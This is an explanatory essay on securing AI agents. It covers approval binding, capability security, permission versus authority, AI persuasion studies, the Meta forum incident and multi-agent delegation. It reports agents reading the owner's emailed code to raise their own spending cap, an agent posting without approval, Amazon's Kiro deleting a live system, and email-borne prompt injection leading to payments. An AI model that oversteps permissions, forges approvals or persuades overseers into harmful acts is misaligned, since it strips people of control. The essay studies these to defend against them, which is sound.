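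The evidence favours the classifier by a wide margin for clearly dangerous commands in a long series of routine ones, even allowing for who collected it. For actions whose danger depends on what the user wants, a person who stops to think still has information that the classifier lacks. Anthropic recommends careful human review of high-stakes changes to live systems and says that the classifier does not replace it. But it is hard to make sure that people review carefully, since Anthropic's own testers approved most of what they were shown.

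The classifier also checks only the agent's own actions. Anthropic designed it never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords to an outside address. A user who wants one of these must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent can still tell the user what to type, and the classifier does not check commands typed in the user's own terminal.

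## Whether the action carried out is the action the person approved

Judging a request well protects nobody if a different action then runs. When an agent asks for approval, the prompt describes an action and the person's click gives permission. If that permission is only loosely tied to the described action, designation and permission are separate again, as they were at Tymshare. An approval resembles a capability only if it permits one specific action and the person saw an accurate description of that action.

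For the person to get what they approved, three conditions must hold:

1. The description is faithful, so the prompt shows what the agent has actually requested.
2. The request matches, so the harness runs the request that the person approved.
3. The effects are contained, so running the request does no more than its wording suggests.

Suppose an administrator approves an agent's request to delete a scratch volume. The prompt might show the scratch volume when the request actually names the payroll volume. The request might name the scratch volume at approval but change to the payroll volume before it runs. Or the correct request might run and also delete a backup that the storage system had linked to the scratch volume.

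European payment law already requires the first two conditions. The code a person enters for a remote payment must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both, and a change to either must cancel the code (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, *Approve What, Exactly?*, 2026). Agent systems are often less strict. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten systems for running agents and could test the link between approval and action in eight. In four of those eight, the action could change after the approval.

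### An approved commit that included another file

In *Approval Laundering*, Wang (2026) measured such failures with no attacker involved. The paper is a single-author working draft, separate from the survey of agent products by Wang, Li and Tian. Wang tested one product, Claude Code, with 19 or 20 runs for each kind of failure.

In the main example, a developer approved the exact command `git commit -m "wip"`. Git records a project's history, and this command saves the changes the developer has selected. The project had a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit, and this hook selected every changed file. When the agent ran the approved command, the commit also included edits to a file of scratch notes that the developer had not meant to commit.

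This unwanted effect occurred in 9 of 20 runs, or 45%. In eight of the nine, the agent ran the approved command exactly as written, and in the other it added a harmless status check. In ten other runs, the agent tried a safer, narrower commit, for instance of only the file it had been working on, but the harness blocked it because the command did not match the approved text. In the last run, the agent attempted no commit.

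With so few runs, the true rate could be between about 26% and 66%. Wang had also planted the hook in the project, so the rate does not predict how often developers encounter the problem. Nobody clicked a prompt in these runs. Wang wrote the approvals into the product's settings beforehand and defined what each one covered.

### A token that ties an approval to seven things

Wang's remedy is a token computed from seven facts about the approval and a secret key:

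token = *H*ₖ(person, agent, session, tool, arguments, scope, expiry)

*H*ₖ is a function that turns the seven facts into a short code. Changing any of the facts changes the code, and nobody can compute the code without the key *k*. The arguments are the details passed to the tool, such as the text of a command, and the scope is the range of commands that the approval covers. One program creates the token at approval and stores it. Before each later action, another program recomputes the code from the action the agent proposes and refuses the action unless it finds a matching, unexpired token.

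Wang tested the token mainly by replaying the recorded runs and checking which actions it would have stopped.

| What went wrong after the approval | Without the token | With the token |
|---|---|---|
| A second agent used an approval given to the first | 18 of 19 runs | **0** |
| An agent used an approval from an earlier session | 20 of 20 | **0** |
| An approved test command read a file outside its apparent scope | 20 of 20 | 20 |
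| The approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 |
| An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| The agent's description omitted the file that the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 |

(The harness by itself stopped all 19 attempts to reach the network with a tool other than the approved one.)

The token removed the failures in which the wrong agent or the wrong session used an approval. In six further live runs it blocked every such attempt, although none of the six agents then finished its task. Calling these failures depends partly on Wang's stipulation that an approval lapses with its session and does not pass to another agent. A user who clicks "always allow" may well expect the rule to still apply the next day. Wang also simulated the earlier session with a made-up identifier instead of recording a real one.

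The token left the failures in which the request was exactly the approved one and its effects were too wide. (The one commit it stopped was the run where the agent had added a status check, because the token required an exact match.) The reason is general. Let *c* be the request, *σ* the state of the computer, including its hooks and installed programs, and *E*(*c*, *σ*) everything that happens when *c* runs. If *P*(*c*) is the set of effects that the approval's wording allows, the third condition is

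*E*(*c*, *σ*) ⊆ *P*(*c*)

A check on the request has access to *c* but not *σ*. The commit command is the same in a project with the hook and a project without it, so the check must allow it in both or refuse it in both. Gallo's proof about the administrator's login has the same structure.

The agent is no better able than the person to notice the difference. In one run, the approved command was `cat`, which displays a file, but Wang had arranged for that name to start another program that also wrote to a file. The agent reasoned that it would be wrong to use its read permission to write, and declined to write anything, but the approved command had already written to the file.

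In Wang's prototype, the secret key is stored in a file that the agent could open with its ordinary file-reading tool, and an agent with the key could make its own tokens. Wang did not test whether agents would do this, and says a real product would have to store the key where the agent cannot reach it.

### Files that change behind an approved file

Wang built the projects in which these failures occurred, while *When the Approved File Is Unchanged* (Hossen, 2026) examined the histories of 20 public software projects. In each, Hossen picked a file that somebody might approve, usually a list of steps for testing or releasing the software, and identified the other files those steps read. Of 542 commits that changed any of these files, 296 (55%) left the approved file untouched. A system that records only the approved file would not detect any of those 296 changes.

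The changes in the histories were ordinary development, but Hossen also demonstrated a deliberate one. A one-line edit to one project's settings file lowered the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero without changing the approved file.

Hossen proposes tying the approval to every file that the run will read, so that a change to any of them cancels it. Across 5,251 commits, a standing approval of this kind would have needed renewal at about one commit in ten, whereas an approval tied to the whole project would have lapsed at every commit.

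Listing the files is the hard part. Hossen drew up lists for 30 cases, then checked them and kept only 8 unchanged, corrected 12 and dropped the other 10. Two commercial coding agents listed every necessary file in 59 of 62 attempts. But two of the three incomplete lists were for setting up cloud services and omitted every file that described those services, and nothing about the lists showed that these files were missing. Hossen concludes that the checking software should take the list from a source it can verify and treat the agent's version as a proposal.

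This would not have helped with the developer's commit, because the hook was there before the approval and nothing changed afterwards that could have cancelled the approval. Wang makes the same point about comparing the computer's state at approval with its state when the command runs. To catch the hook, someone or something would have to work out beforehand what the command would do in that project, which Wang leaves as an open problem.

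### A description that the agent does not write

A compromised agent that writes its own approval messages can make a harmful action look harmless. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes to take the description out of the agent's hands. Weng adapts a rule from digital signatures, that a signer should see exactly what they are signing, and calls the result consent integrity. It has four parts:

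- a trusted program, separate from the agent, writes the description from the action itself;
- the description includes everything that matters for security, such as data leaving the computer or files that nobody could recover;
- the agent can neither alter the prompt on the screen nor answer it;
- the approval works only for the action that the person saw.

In Weng's design, every action goes through this trusted program. The program intercepts each command before it runs, unpacks any disguised parts, reads any script the command would start, and reports what it finds. It shows the agent's explanation only as text marked untrusted. It also takes a fingerprint of the exact command and blocks any different command from running under the same approval.

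No program can work out in advance what every command will do. Weng therefore guarantees only that the program labels whatever it cannot analyse as "uninspectable" and never presents it as safe. To limit the number of prompts, the prototype allows harmless-looking uses of tools on a trusted list without asking the person.

Weng tested the prototype on two public collections of commands. Of 1,330 known ways to misuse ordinary tools, it let 10.0% through without flagging them, all of which used a tool on the trusted list. It flagged the rest, but for about two thirds of those it could report only that the command was uninspectable. It also marked 87.0% of 28,798 examples of normal use as uninspectable. Lengthening the list of trusted tools would reduce needless prompts but let more misuse through unflagged. Weng found no way to avoid this trade-off in a program that examines only the command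 about to run.

A warning on seven commands out of eight is close to useless because people quickly tire of prompts. The test also leaves out much of the design, since Weng assumed, and did not build, the parts that route every action through the trusted program and protect the prompt from the agent. The test did not include any commercial agents.

Descriptions are easier to get right when the possible actions are few and have a fixed form. *The Verifiable Action Card* (Irshad, Mughees and colleagues, 2026) describes a working web browser built on this idea. When an agent is about to submit a form, the browser reads the recipient, the amount and the destination from the form itself and shows them in its own window, where the web page cannot alter them. As the data leaves, the browser checks the recipient and amount again and stops the submission if either has changed.

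Irshad and colleagues tested several AI models on 24 tasks, 13 of them attacks. Attacks succeeded in 78% of trials without confirmation and in 72% with an ordinary confirmation, whose wording came from the web page. With the new card, no attacks succeeded, and the agents completed legitimate tasks about as often as before. But the approver was a simulation that always refused when the card showed a high-risk warning, so the study didn't test whether people would heed one. The result shows only that, in every attack that got as far as submitting a form, the browser either gave a warning or caught the change in its final check.

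Kodathala and colleagues tested approvers that could make mistakes, using 15 AI models rather than people to approve or refuse an agent's requests. The models caught 30% of attacks when the agent wrote the descriptions of its requests, and 98% when the descriptions were computed from the requests themselves. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of placeholder text in the test materials.

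### Whether a person approved at all

An approval can be exact and truthfully worded and still not come from a person. In *I-HITL*, Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues (2026) show this happening with a digital wallet made by Circle, a payments company. The owner can cap an agent's spending, and raising the cap requires entering a code that Circle emails to the owner. Breckenridge and colleagues gave agents a wallet with a low cap, access to the owner's email, and three invoices that together exceeded the cap. They ran the task 20 times with each of ten AI models. With no attacker present, nine models read the code from the inbox and raised their own cap in at least one run.

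The code was supposed to show that the owner agreed, but it showed only that somebody could read the owner's email. (Circle has since warned customers not to give an agent access to that inbox.)

Breckenridge and colleagues then ask what a service would need in order to know that a person saw and approved a particular message, even if the agent has taken over that person's computer. The name I-HITL stands for "inalienable human-in-the-loop", meaning a human approval that the agent cannot take away. They want a system to accept every genuine approval and no false one, and they prove that this is impossible if everything between the person and the service passes through the compromised computer. The agent can see whatever the person sees and send whatever the person could send. It can therefore work out what the person would have sent to approve a request, and send that while the person refuses.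 The service receives the same message either way. (The proof assumes that the person and the service share no secret from the start.)

A solution therefore needs something outside the agent's control, such as a separate device, but not every device will do. Breckenridge and colleagues prove that a device is enough exactly when both of these hold:

- it can show the person something the agent cannot read, or receive something from the person that the agent cannot forge;
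- it can receive something from the service that the agent cannot read, or send the service something that the agent cannot forge.

Emailed codes and ordinary authenticator apps fail this test. Breckenridge and colleagues' own phone app, Countersign, meets it in the following way.

1. When the person enrols, the phone creates a signing key inside secure hardware, and Google's or Apple's systems confirm to the service that the key belongs to a genuine copy of the app.
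2. The service sends the message that needs approval, which may travel through the compromised computer.
3. The phone displays the message, and the person approves it with a fingerprint or face scan.
4. The phone signs that message, and the service acts only if the signature fits the message it sent.

If the agent alters the message on its way to the phone, the person's signature is valid only for the altered version, and the service rejects it. The key cannot leave the phone, so the person cannot give it to the agent, even if they want the agent to handle approvals.

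The guarantee depends on the phone's operating system being sound, which the service cannot confirm on an iPhone. Breckenridge and colleagues also assume the third condition, that the service is honest and carries out exactly what the person approved. A signature proves that the phone displayed a message and that its owner put a finger on the sensor. Breckenridge and colleagues don't consider whether the owner read or understood the message.

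A second device may be unnecessary for less extreme threats. Kodathala and colleagues found that it had no measurable benefit over a trustworthy prompt on the same computer. A second device becomes important when the agent can control that computer's screen or answer its prompts.

### How much of a capability an approval can provide

The link between designation and permission carries over well to approvals when software can write down the whole action. A signed approval that fixes a payment's payee and amount leaves little open, so it works much like a single-use capability. A shell command is much harder to specify fully, because it names a program whose effects depend on the environment it runs in. A standing rule such as "allow any test command" is even less like a capability for one action. Even in the favourable cases, the protection is only as good as the software that enforces it.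 *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveyed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found none that proved its enforcement correct.

Hardy's remedy also limited a program's effects, which an approval does not do. His redesigned compiler could do little damage because it held only a few references. When Git ran the approved commit, both Git and the hook had all the developer's permissions. If Git had received access only to the files that the developer had selected, the hook could not have added the notes. Wang calls the token a "keyed capability", but it controls only whether a command may start. Limiting the effects requires real capabilities, or some other form of confinement, for the program that the command starts.

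The largest loss is the check on the requester's own authority. Hardy's remedy stopped customers who held no capability to the billing file, but an agent that asks for approval needs no prior right to the thing it names, because the person's approval supplies the permission. If the agent asks to delete the payroll volume, the prompt describes the request truthfully, and the administrator approves it, a system that meets all three conditions will delete payroll. Only the administrator's judgement could prevent that, and the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the plainly dangerous commands they saw. In simulations by Kodathala and colleagues, an agent that sent a flood of requests got a harmful one past a simulated human approver 45% to 60% of the time, even with truthful descriptions and exact matching.

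## Whether limiting an AI's access limits what it can bring about through people

A company can deny an AI permission to delete anything, and sound software will enforce that limit no matter what the AI tries. But the people who read the AI's output keep their own permissions and can delete things on its advice. How much the company has limited the AI therefore depends partly on how those people respond to what they read.

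### Permission and authority

Mark Miller, who co-wrote the 2003 paper on capability myths, analysed the gap between permission and authority in his doctoral thesis, *Robust Composition* (2006).

His example uses /etc/passwd, the file in which a Unix system lists its user accounts. Alice has permission to write to the file. Bob doesn't, but he may send messages to Alice, and she writes whatever text he asks for. Bob therefore has authority to write to the file. The system's permission records show that Bob can message Alice and that she can write to the file, but they don't show whether she will do as he asks, which depends on her behaviour.

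Miller was criticising earlier research that had studied permissions alone and treated every program as potentially hostile. That method is safe but too pessimistic, because it rejects arrangements that are harmless only because a well-behaved program stands in the middle. He compares several ways to estimate what Bob might do, and three of them nest inside one another:

actual authority ⊆ limit from known behaviour ⊆ limit from permissions alone

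Nobody can calculate actual authority in practice, since it depends on everything the programs involved will ever do. The outermost limit is easy to calculate by assuming that Alice might do anything she is able to do. The middle limit also uses whatever is reliably known about how some of the parties behave, and Miller considers it the most useful of the three. The simplest check is to look up what Bob himself may currently access, but this is unsafe because it ignores what Alice might do. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later formally defined these ideas in a small programming language.

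A company that asks only which systems its AI can reach is making that simplest check.

### One text channel and an administrator

In another version of the earlier example of the company with 40 storage volumes, the AI's only ability is to show text to an administrator, who can delete any volume.

AI → text → administrator → delete command → any of the 40 volumes

Let *A* be the set of 40 possible deletions and *M* the set of messages the AI is able to come up with. Let *π*(*m*) be the set of deletions the administrator carries out after reading message *m*, which may be empty. Through the administrator, the AI can cause

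*E* = the union of *π*(*m*) over every *m* in *M*

If the administrator does whatever the AI asks, then *E* = *A*, because the AI can name any volume in a message. The AI therefore has authority over all 40 volumes without having permission over any of them. This requires no intelligence, since a program that printed volume names at random would eventually cause the company to lose all 40.

If the administrator acts only on requests that pass a check, *E* depends on what the check is based on. If the administrator compares each name with a list of three volumes, drawn up beforehand without the AI's help, *E* contains at most those three deletions, because nothing the AI writes can change the list. If the administrator instead reads the AI's reasons and decides whether they are convincing, *E* contains every deletion for which the AI can find a convincing message, and a more skilled AI will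 find such messages for more deletions.

| How the administrator responds | What the AI can cause | Does the AI's skill matter? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes whatever it names | Deletion of any of the 40 | No |
| Deletes only volumes on a fixed list of three | Deletion of any of the three | No |
| Deletes whatever it gives convincing reasons for | Deletion of any volume it can make a case for | **Yes** |

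A program's skill affects how much harm its messages do in practice, but not the worst they could do. A random text generator could in principle print any message that a brilliant AI could write, so the worst case for this administrator is the same with both. But the generator would almost never produce a plausible story that payroll is a leftover copy, while a language model can write one in seconds.

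The guarantee on direct access holds however intelligent the AI is. If the AI sends its own delete command without permission to delete, the storage system refuses it, as it would for any program. This assumes that the storage system works as designed. Miller also limits his analysis to the channels a system openly provides, so it doesn't cover a program that leaks information by, say, varying how long it takes to reply.

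Real administrators do not respond the same way every time. If an administrator accepts 1% of bad requests, and the lapses are independent, the chance of at least one acceptance in 100 bad requests is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. The company can reduce that chance by limiting how many requests the AI may make. A more persuasive AI would raise the 1% acceptance rate.

Miller's middle limit must be based on reliable information. That a session holds references to only three volumes is reliable, but that an administrator will refuse a dangerous request is not, given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers approved. Miller also notes that what counts as permission depends on the level at which one looks at a system. An administrator who always complies is effectively part of the mechanism that grants access, so the company might as well record the AI as having permission to use all 40 volumes.

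### What capability security promises against advanced AI

Miller later extended the guarantee on direct access to cover an AI more intelligent than people. In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue that so far as a system is formally secure, its security is "independent of the intelligence of the attacker". A proof that no sequence of requests will open a file holds however clever the requests are. They think most of the necessary techniques, including capabilities, have existed since the 1960s and 1970s, so engineers could finish secure systems before such an AI arrives.

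Their best example is seL4, the small core of an operating system, which has a formal proof of security and has withstood a full-scale simulated attack. They acknowledge that the proof holds only if the hardware behaves as its model describes, and that a manufacturer could build in a backdoor. They also expect most of the industry to reject a security mechanism that costs even 3% more.

The DAO, another of their cases, shows how little a sound platform guarantees about whoever uses it. The DAO was a program that ran on Ethereum, a shared computing platform built on a blockchain. In 2016 an attacker exploited a bug in the program and took about $60 million, even though Ethereum enforced its own rules correctly throughout. An administrator with broad permissions is in a similar position, because the platform carries out whatever they decide, for good or bad reasons.

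Peterson and colleagues count users among the parts of a computer system that an attacker can exploit. They also treat access control as one of six ways to keep a party that acts on a request in line with the requester's interests, alongside methods such as incentives and monitoring, and say that access control alone misses some harms. They quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2003 warning that a superintelligence confined to secure hardware and a text interface might still talk its handlers into releasing it. They cannot rule this out, but they find such gullibility implausible and suggest that experiments might help to measure it.

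Their proof and Bostrom's warning are compatible, since the proof concerns what the AI can do itself and the warning concerns *E*. The disagreement is about how people respond. Bostrom's example is also something unusually hard to persuade people to do. Releasing a confined superintelligence is a momentous act that its handlers would have been told to refuse, whereas deleting a volume or changing a setting is routine for an administrator. An AI could do serious harm through routine acts without persuading anyone to do something that felt like releasing it.

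### Systems that only answer questions

Some researchers hope to avoid the danger by building AI that only answers questions. Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions, stating how uncertain it is, instead of acting in the world to imitate or please people.

As in the storage example, the system produces text and a reader has permission to act. If the administrator asks which volumes nobody needs, and deletes payroll because the reply includes it, the data is just as lost as if the AI had demanded its deletion. So removing the AI's other means of acting cannot by itself make its answers harmless.

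More important here, Bengio and colleagues also want the system to have no goals of its own. A system with a goal may search for the message that gets the administrator to advance that goal, but a system without one would have no reason to use its skill to find the words that work on a particular reader. This would remove the most worrying way in which *E* grows with intelligence. The system could still make honest mistakes, and the user could still supply a goal. If a user repeatedly asks what to do next to achieve a certain result, does it and reports back, the user and the question-answering system together form an agent.

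The worry applies beyond this one design. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) describes the case in which an AI that cannot yet act on its own convinces people to act for it. Whether it could do so depends partly on how much its text persuades them, and there is now a good deal of evidence about that.

### How strongly AI text moves people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough comparison of AI with human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations among 6,923 participants. In the studies of opinion, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy position on a 100-point scale, conversed by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. Participants did not learn whether their partner was an AI or a human. A comparison group chatted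 with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

The debaters who served as human persuaders had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the policy positions, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Some returned after coaching that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said in their place.

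| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. This suggests that a company can weaken an AI's influence by limiting how much and how fast it writes, though even with these limits the AI moved opinion by nearly ten points.

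The number of factual claims in a conversation was a better predictor of how far it moved opinion than the number of accurate claims. When more of their partner's claims were false, participants were barely more likely to feel that it had made things up. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion from manipulation because persuasion offers people reasons they can inspect and reject. Participants in these conversations could inspect the reasons but couldn't tell the true ones from the false ones, so weighing the reasons given for a request may be a weak check on it.

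The AI also persuaded people to act, on a small scale. In a separate experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. Those who had talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more than the comparison group, and those who had talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more.

When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with 2,782 participants five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate. This decline is a serious limit for political campaigns, which need opinions to last until an election. It is less of a safeguard when an AI persuades an administrator, who has to stay persuaded only long enough to type a command.

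Influence also varies between models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 participants and found Anthropic's Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. The effect a program can have through readers who judge its arguments therefore depends on the program, which directly supports the last row of the administrator's table.

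### Eight weeks of hints and one open conversation

All these participants sat down to a conversation with a partner who was trying to change their minds. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested something closer to ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three conditions:

- a chatbot that quietly argued against the participant's view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up;
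- an unmodified chatbot;
- an unmodified chatbot, followed by one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or about 21 percentage points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into a debate.

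Similarly, Tadepalli finds no evidence that persuasive AI is changing minds outside studies, even though it is available to every political campaign and intelligence agency. Simon likewise expects it to be hard to turn the ability to persuade into real influence.

Much of this reassurance depends on how hard it is to get people's attention. A chatbot can argue about economic policy only when the subject comes up, and many users may never raise it. The administrator has asked the AI which volumes to delete, and will read the answer closely enough to find a name in it. That makes the administrator more like the participants in the open conversation. But the administrator also resembles the covert group, because an AI that recommends a deletion doesn't announce that it is trying to persuade anybody.

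*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested a notice telling people that a chatbot intended to persuade them, using 60 British policy questions on which AI had previously proved persuasive. The notice reduced the chatbot's effect on all 60, by an estimated two points or more. So the same text can be less persuasive when readers are on their guard. But such a notice is useful only if it is true, and a company that uses an AI as an adviser doesn't usually know when the AI has its own purpose in giving advice.

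### What these studies cannot show about administrators

None of the participants in the persuasion studies had permission to do anything with serious consequences. They risked nothing by changing a political opinion, and the most any of them could give away was a pound the researchers had just handed them. An administrator who deletes the wrong volume may lose their job, so they have more reason to be careful.

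An administrator can also check facts, for example by opening a volume to see whether it holds payroll data. Participants in the studies had much less opportunity to check a doubtful claim in the middle of a 14-minute chat, and looking things up can't settle a question such as whether Britain should adopt some policy. For these reasons, the studies may exaggerate how easily an AI could lead an administrator into a harmful act.

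Other differences suggest the opposite. Many participants started out opposed to the position they heard defended, whereas the administrator usually has no view about a particular volume and has asked the AI for one, so the AI only has to supply a name. The participants also didn't know their partner, while an administrator may have worked with the same AI for months. If the AI has nearly always been right, checking every answer will seem a waste of time, and the rare wrong answer will get through. Its reliability then increases what it can bring about, even without any attempt at persuasion.

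A shift of 13 points on a 100-point scale is also only an average change in agreement, and there is no formula for converting it into the share of administrators who would delete payroll. The experiments on approval prompts and compromised agents come closer to the administrator's situation, but they measured what people failed to notice and did not vary how persuasive the AI was.

The studies show that AI text can have a large effect on readers, and that the effect varies with the model, the speed and length of its messages, and what readers know about its purpose. These findings rule out treating *E* as fixed when readers decide by judging the AI's reasons, but they do not show how large *E* is in any workplace.

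### An answer on Meta's internal forum

The incident at Meta in March 2026 is the best-documented case of an AI causing harm through an employee's action. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* first reported it, based on internal messages and an incident report, and a Meta spokesperson confirmed it.

A software engineer was using an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question, and the agent posted its flawed answer on an internal forum without the engineer's approval. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, it was the colleague who followed the advice.

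The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) reports that the resulting exposure of company and user data lasted almost two hours, while ITPro had reported more than two hours. Meta told The Verge that "no user data was mishandled".

The agent could read the question and post on the forum. It may or may not have been able to change who had access to the data, but an employee with the necessary permission made that change. The only thing the agent reportedly did without approval was publish an answer, although the headlines call it "rogue". As far as the accounts show, it made no special effort to persuade anybody. The employee followed its answer, much like the administrator who deletes whatever the AI names.

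Limits on access can prevent damage that an AI would do itself. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, reports that in December Kiro, an AI coding assistant at Amazon Web Services, tried to fix a problem in a live system by deleting the system and rebuilding it. The outage lasted 13 hours. Without permission to delete the system, Kiro would have needed somebody to agree to do it. In the Meta accident, denying the agent permission over the data would have made no difference, because the agent never used any such permission.

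A different limit could have broken the chain. The engineer wanted an analysis, and the agent needed no permission to post on the forum in order to provide one. If the harness had shown the answer only to the engineer, one person would have read it first and might have corrected it. On the forum, the agent had as many potential deputies as there were readers. If reader *i* would carry out the set of actions *E*ᵢ after reading its posts, then through all *n* of them the agent can cause

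*E* = *E*₁ ∪ *E*₂ ∪ … ∪ *E*ₙ

An AI can bring about a great deal through the people who read its messages if just one of them is trusting and has broad permissions, however careful the others are. Permission to post a message may give an agent more authority than any of its other permissions, even though it looks harmless when listed with them.

Information Age reports that Meta, like Amazon, blamed people for the accident. Meta said it would not have happened if the engineer who followed the advice had known better or made other checks, and concluded that engineers should stay sceptical of what agents tell them. Meta is probably right about the accident, but scepticism is a reliable precaution only if every reader applies it to every post. Taking away most engineers' power to open user data to their colleagues would reduce the worst harm that any agent's advice could cause, though engineers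 would then have to ask someone else whenever they had a good reason to use that power.

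## Whether the problem is easier to solve when the deputy is another system

An AI that lacks a permission can ask another program for help instead of a person. Engineers have far more control over that program than over how an employee handles a message, because they decide what the program may read, which permissions it starts with and what it records. This control may make the problem easier to solve, even when the program is a language model and so tends to do what it is told.

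### Why agents accept requests from other agents

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework prepared for the Australian government, defines the failure much as Gallo does, but with AI agents as both requester and deputy. The deputy treats the request as a properly approved instruction. The failure can happen only in systems that let agents hand tasks to each other.

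Reid and colleagues consider language models especially susceptible to the problem because developers generally do not train them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt. If the company with 40 storage volumes replaced its administrator with a storage agent that can delete any of them, a reporting AI with read-only access might get the payroll volume deleted just by naming it in a request.

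In some systems an agent can create its own deputy by configuring and starting a second agent with permissions the first lacks, then telling it what to do. The second agent may have no other source of instructions, so it has little reason to refuse.

Reid and colleagues recommend narrowing permissions at every handover and checking authority again at every sensitive action. They also say that no agent should be able to delegate more authority than it currently holds. This last rule stops an agent from creating a more powerful deputy, but it also restricts legitimate requests for help. For example, a reporting AI that can only read cannot give a storage agent permission to delete. Someone else has to grant it, such as an administrator who allows the storage agent to delete two scratch volumes and lets the reporting AI say when they are no longer in use.

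### A read-only task that ends in a payment

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) traces a constructed example in which a user asks for a summary of the invoices in an inbox. An agent called the orchestrator takes the request and can pass parts of it to other agents. The table also shows what would happen if permission were passed only as a capability.

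| Step | What happens in the example | With capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user authorises the orchestrator to summarise invoices | The orchestrator receives a capability to read the inbox |
| 2 | The orchestrator reads a message that contains an outsider's text | No change |
| 3 | The text asks for a payment | No change |
| 4 | The orchestrator passes the request to a finance agent but not the read-only limit | The orchestrator can pass on only its capability to read |
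| 5 | The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays | The finance agent has nothing that the payment tool will accept. **The payment stops here** |
| 6 | The payment service knows who called it but not that an email prompted the call | The service receives no valid request |

The capability would not stop the outsider's text from deceiving either agent. It would stop the deceived agents from paying.

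The last column assumes that the finance agent has no payment permission of its own, but a company would normally give it one because its job is to make payments. The agent could then ignore the read capability and use its own credential. To prevent this, the company would have to start the agent with no permissions and grant them with each task.

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) built a system that works roughly this way. It issues signed tokens that each let one agent perform one kind of action on one resource for a short time. An agent can delegate a token, but it cannot change the action or resource, or increase the time limit or number of permitted calls. A token for reading therefore cannot become a token for paying, and an ordinary message between agents carries no permission.

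A finance agent may still hold a valid payment token for another reason, so the system also checks where the payee's name came from. It refuses a payee named only in untrusted text, such as an email, but accepts one the user named in the request.

Surapani and colleagues go further, claiming that the confused deputy cannot arise under a strict capability design. Rajani and colleagues' examples show that this is too strong. If the user asks the finance agent to pay an invoice, the agent needs a capability to pay, and a forged invoice can still supply the wrong amount. Strict designs are also rare. In the work they reviewed, Surapani and colleagues found no framework that enforced one from the user to the final tool.

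### Checking the tool, the values and the requester

Developers often build agents on frameworks, ready-made software for connecting a model to tools. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public code of LangChain (with its companion LangGraph), LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to a payments company. The aim was to find out whether the software checks the specific values in a model's tool request before acting on it.

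All three products let a developer choose which tools an agent may call. Mellafe Zuvic calls this "capability gating", but an entry on a list of tools is not a capability in Hardy's sense. By default, none of the products checks whether the values passed to a tool are authorised. They may check that an account number has the right format, but not that the agent should be paying that account. Developers can add such a check.

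To demonstrate the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a tool call that a deceived model might produce, to replace a simulated merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain made the change, and a similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result. The finding about Stripe comes from reading the toolkit's code, and Stripe's servers may run checks that the audit could not cover.

Mellafe Zuvic then put a checking program called ScopeGate between the model and the tools. ScopeGate compares accounts with an approved list, caps amounts, and requires a key that prevents a payment from going through twice. It refused the change of account, 48 prepared attempts to get around its checks, and 29 unauthorised requests from an AI attacker that learned the reason for each refusal. In a separate test, it allowed all ten legitimate requests. An earlier version had accepted "not a number" as a payment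 amount because the software did not count that as greater than the limit.

These results support checking values, but values alone do not show whom the agent is acting for. Mellafe Zuvic's definition of authorisation includes the requester, yet ScopeGate's published procedure never uses the requester's identity. Suppose an administrator is allowed to delete the test project's results, but the reporting AI is not. Both send the storage agent an identical request to delete the volume that holds those results. A check on only the tool and the volume would have to allow both requests or refuse both.

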